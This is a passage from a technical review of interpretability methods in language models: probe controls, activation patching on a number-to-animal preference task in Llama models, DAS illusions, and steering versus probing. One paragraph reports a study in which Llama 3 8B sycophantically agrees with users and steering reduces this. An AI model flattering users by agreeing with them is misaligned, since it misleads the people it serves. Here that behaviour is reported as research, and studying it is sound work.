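Researchers can also train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. Hewitt and Liang, who proposed a version of this in 2019, called the difference selectivity. A large difference shows that the probe isn't simply memorising, but it doesn't rule out confounds, since layout and vocabulary predict the real labels and not the shuffled ones. Sahoo and colleagues ran a permutation test of this general kind, and their confounded probe passed it (p < 0.0002).

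In the owl case, shuffling the scores is most useful if each number appears in several differently worded prompts, some for training and some for testing. A probe that merely recognises numbers could then learn each number's random score and reproduce it on the test prompts, and its success would show that recognising numbers is enough. With one prompt per number, no probe could predict the random score of a held-out number, so the control would look reassuring even for a probe that merely recognises numbers.

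Matching the formats would mean comparing numbers of the same length and similar frequency. Subtracting the result for the wrong animals, as Velmurugan does with cosines, would also help.

Scores for 18 animals after 1,110 prompts do not amount to 19,980 independent observations. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026), a study of GPT-2's errors, found that treating every generated token as a separate observation inflated statistical significance by a factor of 4 to 16, because tokens from the same prompt resemble one another.

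The static-vector control is the most relevant to the choice between fixed vectors and context, and it requires reading the fixed vector and the hidden state with the same method. Velmurugan's correlation of 0.188 comes from a fixed formula, the cosine, applied to the number's output vector. A trained probe on the hidden state would probably do better, but so might a trained probe on the output vector. One would have to fit both probes to the same numbers and test them on the same held-out numbers. If the hidden state still gave better predictions, the difference would be a fair measure of what the layers make easier to read.

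## Testing whether a hidden state controls the answer

A trained probe may recover information that the model never uses. Finding out whether a hidden state affects the answer requires changing the state and checking whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this by copying a hidden state from one run of the model (the donor) into another (the recipient) and letting the recipient run finish.

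*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. A researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one of the new states with the corresponding saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved state carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so the patch can't show which parts of the model handle those shared features. It traces only the difference between the prompts, which in the owl experiment is the number.

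### Swapping states between two number prompts

Suppose the donor prompt is about 087 and the recipient prompt is about 412. Velmurugan first runs the model on both and records the animals' scores. Velmurugan then runs the 412 prompt again, but at one chosen layer replaces the hidden state at the last position before the answer with the state from the same layer and position of the 087 run. All other positions keep their own states, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the animals' scores match those of the 087 run, the copied state controlled the answer.

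Velmurugan drew 256 three-digit numbers at random before looking at any outcomes, formed 128 pairs, and patched each pair in both directions at five depths. Both Llama models received the same pairs. The score for an animal a after a prompt about the number n is a contrast, which cancels any shift common to all the animals:

z_a(n) = logit of a − average logit of the other 17 animals.

For each animal and depth, Velmurugan then fitted a regression over the patched runs:

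z_a(patched) = α + β z_a(d) + γ z_a(r) + ε.

Here z_a(d) and z_a(r) are the scores from the unpatched donor and recipient runs, α is a constant and ε is the error. The donor coefficient β is how much the patched score rises when the donor's score is one unit higher and the recipient's is unchanged. The recipient coefficient γ measures how much the patched score still depends on the recipient's own score. If β is 1 and γ is 0, the answer follows the copied state completely.

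| Relative depth | 8B, donor β | 8B, recipient γ | 70B, donor β | 70B, recipient γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.007 | 0.989 |
| 0.50 | 0.038 | 0.943 | 0.773 | 0.189 |
| 0.75 | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.072 |
| about 0.90 | 0.780 | 0.244 | 0.948 | 0.061 |
| about 0.97 | 0.974 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.020 |

The models differ most at half depth. Suppose the owl's score is 4 in the donor run and −1 in the recipient run. Ignoring the constant, the expected score after a patch halfway through the 8B model is 0.038 × 4 + 0.943 × (−1), or about −0.8, which is close to the recipient's original −1. In the 70B model it is 0.773 × 4 + 0.189 × (−1), or about 2.9, which is much closer to the donor's 4.

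The area under the donor curve summarises all five depths. It rises from 0.254 in the 8B model to 0.540 in the 70B model, a difference of 0.286 (interval 0.272 to 0.300). It rises for all 18 animals, whereas the area for readability hardly changes. Velmurugan joins the measured points with straight lines, which is crude because β jumps from 0.007 to 0.773 between two neighbouring points in the 70B model. But if β never falls with depth, this can't account for the difference, since the measured values limit the area to between 0.16 and 0.35 for the 8B model and between 0.42 and 0.66 for the 70B model.

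Comparing the models at the same relative depth could still mislead, because half of the 70B model is 40 layers and half of the 8B model is 16. Velmurugan therefore also compared them with eight layers left to run, where β is 0.592 in the 8B model and 0.948 in the 70B model. The comparison is less clear when layers are counted from the start. β passes 0.5 between layers 16 and 24 in the 8B model and between layers 20 and 40 in the 70B model, so the larger model may well need more layers to reach that point. It then has at least 40 layers left, while the 8B model has at most 16.

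### What the method fixes in advance

The experiment's design fixes both ends of the donor curve. Before the first layer, the state at the answer position is the input vector for "the" in both runs, so the patch replaces a vector with an identical one and β is 0. After the last layer, the model computes every logit from this state alone, so copying it reproduces the donor's scores and β is 1. Both values would be the same for any model and any pair of prompts with the same last token. The values of 0.974 and 0.984 near the end are therefore almost no evidence about owls, and only the depth at which the state gains control of the answer is informative.

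A low β at an early layer has two possible explanations. The donor's state may contain little about 087 because no attention head has yet brought that information to the answer position. Or the state may already contain the information, but later heads read 412 from the unchanged prompt and outweigh it. The value of 0.038 halfway through the 8B model fits either explanation. Repeating the patch and then blocking the answer position's attention to the earlier text could distinguish them. If β rose sharply, the copied state must already have contained the information about 087.

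A high β doesn't show where the model converts the number into an animal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched component already includes the effects of every earlier layer of the donor run. Halfway through the 70B model, the copied state might therefore already favour owls, or it might only record that the number was 087, which later layers then turn into a preference for owls. Both would give a β of about 0.77. The patch shows when the answer position has received the relevant information from the number, but the conversion could happen before or after that.

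### Controls and a failed estimator

If the patch carries information about a particular number, the patched score should be unrelated to the scores of numbers other than the donor. When Velmurugan reassigned the donors' scores to the wrong numbers, β stayed close to zero at every depth. Matching each animal's patched score with a different animal's donor score gave areas within 0.08 of zero. Slightly negative values are expected in this check because the 18 contrasts always add up to zero, so a rise in one lowers the others on average.

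Patching a state into its own run changed nothing, which rules out errors in the code that copies the states. The difference between the models ranged only from 0.285 to 0.288, depending on which pair of numbers was left out. With raw logits instead of contrasts, the areas were 0.267 and 0.541.

An earlier version of the analysis failed the check with wrong donors. Unlike the regression above, it subtracted the recipient's score, so the donor variable and the outcome shared that term. One natural version would regress z_a(patched) − z_a(r) on z_a(d) − z_a(r). Suppose a late patch makes the answer follow the true donor completely, and someone replaces the donor's score in the formula with that of an unrelated number. If all the scores are independent and equally variable, the slope should be 0, but it is 0.5, so the unrelated number would seem to have half the control. This happens because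 the covariance equals the variance of z_a(r), while the predictor has twice that variance.

The same circularity affected the regression of P/Q on Q in Chauhan and Shah's survey of animals. Velmurugan noticed it in a trial on the 8B model, switched to a regression with the recipient's score as a separate predictor, and recorded the change before collecting the comparison data. The repair was sensible, and the failed check is a good reason to run such controls even when the main result looks convincing.

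### Sufficient, necessary, and part of a circuit

Copying a state into a run where the behaviour is absent tests whether the state is sufficient to produce it, while replacing the state in a run where the behaviour is present tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how the two tests can disagree. Suppose a model names the owl only when two attention heads both send the right signal. Replacing either head's output would stop the model naming the owl, but copying only one head's output into a run where both signals are missing would not make it name the owl. If either signal were enough, copying one head's output would make the model name the owl, and replacing only one would have no effect.

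The second arrangement occurs in GPT-2. When researchers disable a head that copies a name into the answer, backup heads start copying it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect, so a head can look much less important than it is.

Velmurugan's swap both brings in the state for 087 and removes the state for 412, so it bears on both sufficiency and necessity. The donor coefficient is good evidence that the state at the answer position is sufficient, from about half depth in the 70B model and somewhat later in the 8B model. The recipient coefficient is nearly a test of necessity. At half depth in the 70B model, γ is 0.189, so the other positions preserve only about a fifth of the recipient's score. But the donor's state strongly favours its own answer, and backup heads might act only when the state favours no answer. Replacing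 the state with an average over many number prompts would better test whether the model has another route from 412 to its preferred animal.

Velmurugan does not claim necessity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends the same restraint for patching in general, because a successful patch identifies something sufficient to change the output, and other parts of the model may also be sufficient.

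Identifying a circuit, the set of components that carry out a task, requires further tests. The patch copies 4,096 numbers at once in the 8B model and 8,192 in the 70B model, so it doesn't show which ones matter or which heads produced them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what would be strong evidence for a proposed circuit: patching it restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and these results hold for new examples. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend path patching, in which the copied state affects only one later component. In the owl case, this could show which heads at the answer position use the state at the number's position.

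### Dormant pathways

Researchers often try to narrow a result down by patching only one direction of a hidden state. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, produces the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

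The paper's smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input x. The units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is the sum of 0 times the first, 2 times the second, and 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first has no effect because its weight is 0, and the second could have an effect but is always 0.

With a recipient input of 1 and a donor input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces the recipient's component in that direction with the donor's, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had changed from 1 to 5, but the third unit is still 1. The patch raised the second unit from 0 to 2 because the two states differ in the first unit, which normally has no effect on the output.

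Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. The model is given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. The researchers measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

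| What they patched in GPT-2 | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| One direction in a feed-forward layer | 46.7% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that the key attention heads cannot read | 127.5% |
| The whole state in the residual stream | 123.6% |

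In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that has no influence by itself. Replacing the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks, so DAS isn't always misleading. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because every update to a position goes into it, so no earlier component at that position can bypass the patch.

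Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They think the results reflect how networks spread information over many units, and they argue that the check also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, for example, the third unit alone is clearly the right direction, but when they remove the part of it that cannot affect the output and patch along the rest, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

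This figure depends on the length of the remaining vector, which Wu and colleagues leave shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the output to 5, although they expect rescaling to make the result worse. The suspicious direction then also gives 5, because only one direction affects the output in a network with a single output. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction gives 2.6 and does better than the right one. Wu and colleagues are therefore correct that the check cannot separate good from bad directions in this example, although it can in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

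They also criticise the evidence from GPT-2, where the patch that removed 46.7% of the preference changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. Makelov and colleagues accept that the feed-forward layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This makes it hard to believe the effect reflects something the layer learned.

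Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how easily DAS finds patches that produce the right answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The pathways are inactive on every normal prompt in the test set and become active only when an intervention pushes a state outside its usual range. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about a king or a queen. When individual units in the pathways showed unusual activity, 81–100% of the successful DAS patches on this task owed most of their effect to the planted pathways. DAS optimises only for the right answer, so the search settled on whichever pathway produced that answer most easily.

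Velmurugan copies whole states, which avoids the problem that Makelov and colleagues describe. In the three-unit network, copying the donor's whole state gives (5, 0, 5), a state the network actually produces.

### Natural states in an unnatural combination

Whole-state patches may make later attention heads respond in a way that they never would in an ordinary run. The state from the 087 run is natural, but the model never produces it in the middle of a prompt about 412, and the later heads have to combine it with states from the 412 prompt.

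In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that interventions often create states outside a model's natural range. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They found such departures in real models with DAS and two other common methods. A departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but they call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim being tested, because an unnatural state can show that a model is capable of some behaviour without showing how the model normally produces it.

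Liu and Chen looked for this kind of harm in models with nothing planted in them. After a successful patch, they forced each later feed-forward unit back into its range in natural runs with the same answer. If the patch had relied on unusual activity, the model's preference should then have shrunk. For successful whole-state patches, it never shrank by more than a typical natural margin in any of the 11 combinations of model and task.

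This is reassuring, but the check can miss nearly all false successes. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of them when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A mismatch between a state for 087 and a prompt about 412 could easily be of the second kind. Measuring how far an edited state lies from natural ones is no substitute, because on the task with "he" and "she", false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine successes did.

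Velmurugan's coefficients β and γ add up to between 0.96 and 1.03 at every measured depth in both models, so the patched scores behave on average like a weighted mean of the two clean scores. This is some further evidence that the conflict between 087 and 412 doesn't regularly set off a third response, which would probably move the sum further from 1. Patching a state into its own run can't test for this, because it creates no conflict.

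### Which edits work at which depth

An experiment with simple calendar sums supports the idea that control moves from the prompt to the answer position. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave three models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is". They then edited hidden states at either end of the prompt:

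- To change the input from May to June, they added the difference between the average states for "June" and "May" at the position of the month.
- To change the answer from September to October, they added the difference between the average final-position states that precede those two answers.

Editing the month had its main effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and editing the last position had its main effect in roughly the last third. The shift from one to the other was fairly sharp, and it also appeared with days of the week and hours of the day. One of the three models was Llama 3.1 8B, where Velmurugan's donor coefficient rises from 0.038 to 0.592 between a half and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The two experiments used different tasks and different edits, so their agreement suggests that the timing in the 8B model isn't specific to numbers and animals.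 Haim and McNamee did not test a larger model, so their results can't show whether the earlier shift at 70B is also general.

They also tested a state's direction and length separately. Giving the last position the average direction for another answer, while keeping its original length, still changed the prediction in late layers. Changing only the length had almost no effect at any depth. They suggest that length mainly affects the model's confidence. That can't be right for the state after the last layer, because RMSNorm removes its length before the model computes any logit. Earlier in the network, length can matter slightly, because later updates are smaller relative to a longer state. The length test was also weak, because it only adjusted each state to the average length for another month or answer, and those averages may hardly differ.

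### Similar states, different predictions

Two states can be close together and still lead to different answers. In the three-token model, the final states after the neutral prompt and the 087 prompt are (7, 1) and (3, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, yet the most likely token changes from "cat" to "owl".

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words with two meanings, such as "bank" and "mouse". They measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between a word's hidden states in two different sentences. They also applied the fixed-head readout at every layer and compared the resulting predictions.

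In GPT-2 Small, the average distance for words with unrelated meanings rose from 0.069 in the early layers to 0.215 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.167 in the late ones. The KL divergence between the predictions kept rising, from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B showed the same rise and partial fall in distance, and their predictions also differed most in the late layers. Scott and colleagues conclude that predictions differ most exactly where the states are closest, but this overstates the result. The states are closest in the early layers, and the late distance in GPT-2 is still more than twice the early one.

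Scott and colleagues then swapped the states between sentences and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the donor sentence. The share was about 0.2–0.4 for early layers, 0.6–0.8 for middle layers and 0.95 for late layers. The early swaps had little effect, since the selected sentence pairs already had an overlap of up to 0.4 before the swap. The late result confirms that the remaining difference between the states is enough to determine the prediction, but the share has to approach 1 in late layers for the same reason that β does in Llama.

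The connection with word meaning is doubtful for some of Scott and colleagues' examples, such as the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The words that settle the meaning of "pen" come after it, and these models process text from left to right, so the state at "pen" is identical in both sentences. In other pairs the states differ, but only because of the words before the ambiguous one, which may reveal little about its meaning. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared reordered sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances. But these sentences share all their words, while many of the ambiguous pairs begin quite differently. The study is therefore better evidence about cosine distance than about how models resolve ambiguity.

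It also does not show that angles between late states are uninformative. Haim and McNamee compared many pairs of states from Wikipedia text and found that, in the late layers, pairs with a larger angle tended to produce predictions that differed more. Both results can be true, since the average angle may shrink with depth while differences in angle become a better guide to differences in prediction. If the states for 087 and 412 moved closer together in Llama's late layers, that would not mean the number had stopped affecting the answer.

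## Information that can be read but does not change the output

A probe can predict a property from a hidden state even when the model doesn't use that property. Many studies train a probe and infer from its success that the model uses the property, without testing this by patching. The inference seems plausible because training rewards a model only for predicting text, so one might expect the model to drop information that doesn't help.

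A model may not use a property that a probe can read from its hidden states. A hidden state starts as a token's input vector, so it carries many details that the current answer doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties such as tense about equally well whether or not the model's task required them.

The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the property, as the probe for kinds of reasoning probably did when it detected task format. Another possibility is that the property is encoded in directions that later layers do not use. Suppose the hidden states of the three-token model had a third entry, and every output vector had a 0 there. A probe could read a property perfectly from that entry. Because of the normalisation, changing the entry would scale all three logits by the same factor, but their order would stay the same.

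### Steering along a probe's direction

Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state during a run to see how the answer changes. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, used it to test whether a direction that is good for reading a property becomes good for changing the answer as training proceeds. The models were six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers released copies saved during training. Xun used eight of these checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four kinds of task. For each combination, Xun measured three things:

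- how well a linear probe separates the two classes of example, as an AUROC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing);
- how well the model's own answer score separates them, where the score is the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit;
- how much this score changes when one adds a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction, compared with random vectors of the same length at the same place.

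The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards at every size. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. In the 12B model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Steering had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, its effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random vectors. Four of the other five effects were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the 12B model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 effects would fall outside that range by chance, so the early negative effects may be real, but the positive one is weak evidence of a real effect.

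The early checkpoints clearly show that a model may not use information that a probe can read. The 12B model's answers were close to chance while the probe was nearly perfect. The tasks contrast answer formats, so the probe may have succeeded from the wording of the prompts alone. The late checkpoints are harder to interpret because the model's answers do reflect the property by then, but steering still has no effect.

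One possible reason is the size of the push. In the 12B model, the typical component of the hidden state along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times the typical component at the start and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that other strengths did no better. The measurements are also noisy in large models. A random push typically changed the 12B score by 0.033, while the average effect of the probe's direction never exceeded 0.016 at any model size. Xun's rule treats effects below the noise level as unresolved, and all 16 results for the 6.9B and 12B models fall below it, including the positive one. The average effects are also small, since a change of 0.016 in a logit difference changes the odds between two answers by less than 2%.

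Xun also divides the effect by the size of the component and gets less than 0.11% at the end of training in the larger models. This percentage is hard to interpret because it divides logits by a length in the hidden state, and it shrinks automatically as the component grows.

Xun preregistered two hypotheses about how the onset of control depends on model size and on training time, but both tests were inconclusive. A smaller replication with two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

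### Reading directions and writing directions

Xun defends the test by arguing that the probe's direction is the straightest path to the answer, so a failure there counts against more elaborate methods too. A small example shows why this need not be so. Let a property c be +1 or −1, let n be unrelated noise, and let the hidden state be

h = (c + n, n).

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, c + n and n, where c is the property of interest and n is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives c exactly, so the direction (1, −1) is a perfect probe. If the later layers add the two entries, they compute c + 2n. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the state leaves this sum unchanged, so steering along the probe direction has no effect. The model still uses the property, because changing c from −1 to +1 raises the sum by 2. Adding the difference between the average states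 for the two values of c, which is (2, 0), reproduces this change. This direction makes a worse probe because it measures only the first entry, which includes the noise.

The same thing happens in general because a good probe cancels noise as well as picking up the property. If states vary in the same bell-shaped way around each class average, the best linear probe is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the averages and Σ is the covariance within a class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a range of directions between this probe and the mean difference:

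w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

A small λ corrects strongly for the covariance, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. The best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect for truthfulness, but the two were about equally effective for sentiment. In 59 of 60 cases across ten depths, the best steering direction lay at least as far towards the mean difference as the best probe did.

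Reusing a probe for steering can therefore weaken the effect, though probably not enough to explain Xun's result. If the Pythia probes had only 21% of the effect of the mean difference, switching to the mean difference would raise an effect of 0.016 to about 0.08, which is still very small. This is a rough comparison, since the models and tasks differ and Xun trained logistic probes instead of using the formula.

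A mean-difference vector can change two behaviors together even when they are distinguishable in the hidden states. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) used one to steer Llama 3 8B away from agreeing with users. The states before sycophantic agreement and before agreement with true statements occupied largely different directions, so the distinction was readable. But the steering vector overlapped about equally with both directions. It cut sycophantic agreement by 89% and also made the model 14% less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Buchan limits the conclusion to this kind of intervention, since editing individual attention heads might separate the two.

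### Similar readouts with different effects

A readout can also mislead about how much a component matters. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a table matching languages to symbols, a passage in one of those languages, and a question about which symbol matched the passage's language. Mazaheri then patched in activations from a donor prompt with a passage in another language. If the donor's language takes effect, the model should answer with the symbol for that language in the original prompt's table. That symbol does not appear in the donor prompt, so the model cannot copy the donor's answer.

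At layer 39 of 64, Mazaheri patched the whole hidden state, the attention update alone, or the output of one attention head. Under the Jacobian lens, all three patches raised the donor's language in the vocabulary ranking by similar amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 powers of ten). But their effects on the answer differed by up to 7.4-fold. Patching the whole state raised the margin of the donor's symbol over unrelated symbols by 2.56, while the other two patches raised it by 0.44 and 0.35. Patching the whole state changed the answer to the predicted symbol in 29 of 80 pairs, compared with 1 of 80 for the attention update.

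The count of 1 against 29 exaggerates the contrast, because a patch that moves the answer most of the way still counts as a failure. The attention update has a real but weak effect, which is unsurprising because patching it leaves in place everything that earlier layers added to the recipient's state.

The lens identifies a direction that affects the answer. When Mazaheri removed the lens direction for the donor's language from the copied whole state, the predicted answer appeared 11–19 percentage points less often. Removing a random direction of matched size had almost no effect. At least half of the patch's effect remained after the lens direction was removed, so other parts of the state matter too. However, the size of the lens reading is a poor guide to how much a component contributes.

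In one condition of the same experiment, the question was whether the passage contained a question mark, which can be answered without identifying the language. A probe still identified the language 57.5% of the time, compared with 80.8% when the question asked for the language and at most 9% with shuffled labels.

### Rhymes at the end of a line

Replacing a whole hidden state avoids having to choose a direction within it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families complete rhyming couplets. They trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the state at the line break, before the model wrote that line. In the largest model of each family, the rhyming word was clearly easier to predict from this state than from the next token's state.

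They then replaced states with those from a run whose first line ended in a different rhyme and counted how often the second line ended in the new rhyme. The table shows the results of replacing the state at every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

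Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. At around layer 30, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Patching the route through those heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state at the best single layer.

The other models still use information about the rhyme, since replacing the last word's state changes the rhyme. The patch at the line break leaves the original last word in the context, where later attention heads can read it directly, so the information at the line break is a redundant copy. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between 1–2% and 75% is too large for the small sample to matter much.

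These results don't rule out planning in the other models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. That could be consistent with Ma and Rui's results if the features act through the last word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in 444 pairs, but notes that its tools could miss a plan spread over many features.

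### Risk choices and demographic identity

People tend to take more risks after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for the distinction between paper and settled outcomes in Gemma 3 4B. They computed a direction by averaging the difference between the model's layer 18 states for settled and paper outcomes over 756 pairs of prompts. In 91% of another 756 pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction. The share was 81% for prompts that asked the model to make a bet or an investment.

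They then steered the model on 648 of these decision prompts, in which it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing towards "settled" at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, and pushing towards "paper" raised it by 12. The median change was zero every time. Within matched pairs, differences along the direction were nearly uncorrelated with differences in wagers (a correlation of 0.07).

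Walsh and Barkett's strongest push, 150, was slightly larger than the natural difference of 137 on the decision prompts, assuming they measured both along the same unit-length direction. This is a reason to think the push wasn't simply too weak, although they applied it only at the latest token. They argue instead that if the push had been too weak, the opposite push would have had the opposite effect, but this doesn't follow because a push that is too weak will fail in both directions.

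Their positive control was also weak. Before any steering, Gemma was right only 52% of the time when asked to classify each outcome as settled or paper. Steering raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%. A model that can barely classify the outcomes correctly may not use the distinction when choosing a wager, but its low accuracy also means that the control couldn't establish whether the steering worked. Some of the control prompts contained the instruction twice, which weakens the control further.

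For demographic identity, the most informative test is to change the prompt. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared Mistral-7B with US survey data on 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18–29. Robbani measured how far apart the groups' survey answers were and how far apart the model's internal representations of the groups were. For the best attention heads, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.63 after correction for having picked the best heads.

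The model's answers hardly reflected this. Replacing one group with another in the prompt moved the predicted answers towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37. If naming a group barely makes the model's answers fit that group better, little that happens inside the model can do so. The measure counts only movement towards the group's real answers, so the predictions may have changed more in other ways.

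Robbani also patched all 32 heads in layer 11. The clearest effect was for groups defined by race and political ideology (p = 0.002), where the internal distances matched the survey relatively poorly, with a correlation of 0.30. For age and party, where the correlation was 0.63, the effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A close match therefore doesn't guarantee a clear effect, but six types of group and patching in one model are too little evidence to conclude that the two are unrelated.

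Predictions from a probe on a single attention head were 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers were. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question came even closer, and the probe recovered almost none of the differences between groups on individual questions. Much of the probe's advantage therefore came from predicting how people in general answer each question.

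### What a failed steering test leaves open

Adding one vector at one place is a weak test of whether a model uses a property. The vector may be a poor direction for changing the property, it may be added too late, or other copies of the information may outweigh the change. Trying other directions doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters. None consistently changed the model's success on new questions, although the tests were small.

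A null result from steering means more if the same method has been shown to work in another case. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked this by steering towards a different answer at the position where the model gives its answer. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so the study draws no conclusion from its steering experiment. Xun's comparison with random vectors is useful, but it can't replace a case in which steering is known to work.

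Steering can also fail on information that the model appears to need. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that steering did not correct a model's errors on medical questions, but erasing the same readable information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Either the model used that information or the erasure also damaged something else that it used.

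### Removing the information

Removal tests show whether performance drops once a property is no longer readable, so they don't require a good writing direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from hidden states and removed the directions it used. They repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the edited states to the model's word-prediction layer and compared the drop in performance with the drop caused by removing the same number of random directions.

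They tested BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
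| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries could be read from BERT's hidden states, but removing them did not lower its accuracy at predicting a word it could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore make some small use of phrase boundaries. Earlier layers could also have used them, since the removal affected only the states that go into the final prediction.

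Removing a property can also make a model seem to use it when it doesn't. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can pick up features that merely correlate with its target, even when the right features alone would allow perfect accuracy. Suppose a state's first entry represents profession and its second represents gender, and a classifier uses only the sign of the first. If the two correlate in the training data, the probe for gender might have the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction from the state (0.5, 1) gives (−0.16, 0.12). The first entry's sign has flipped, so the classifier gets the profession wrong, and amnesic probing would count this as evidence that the classifier relied on gender.

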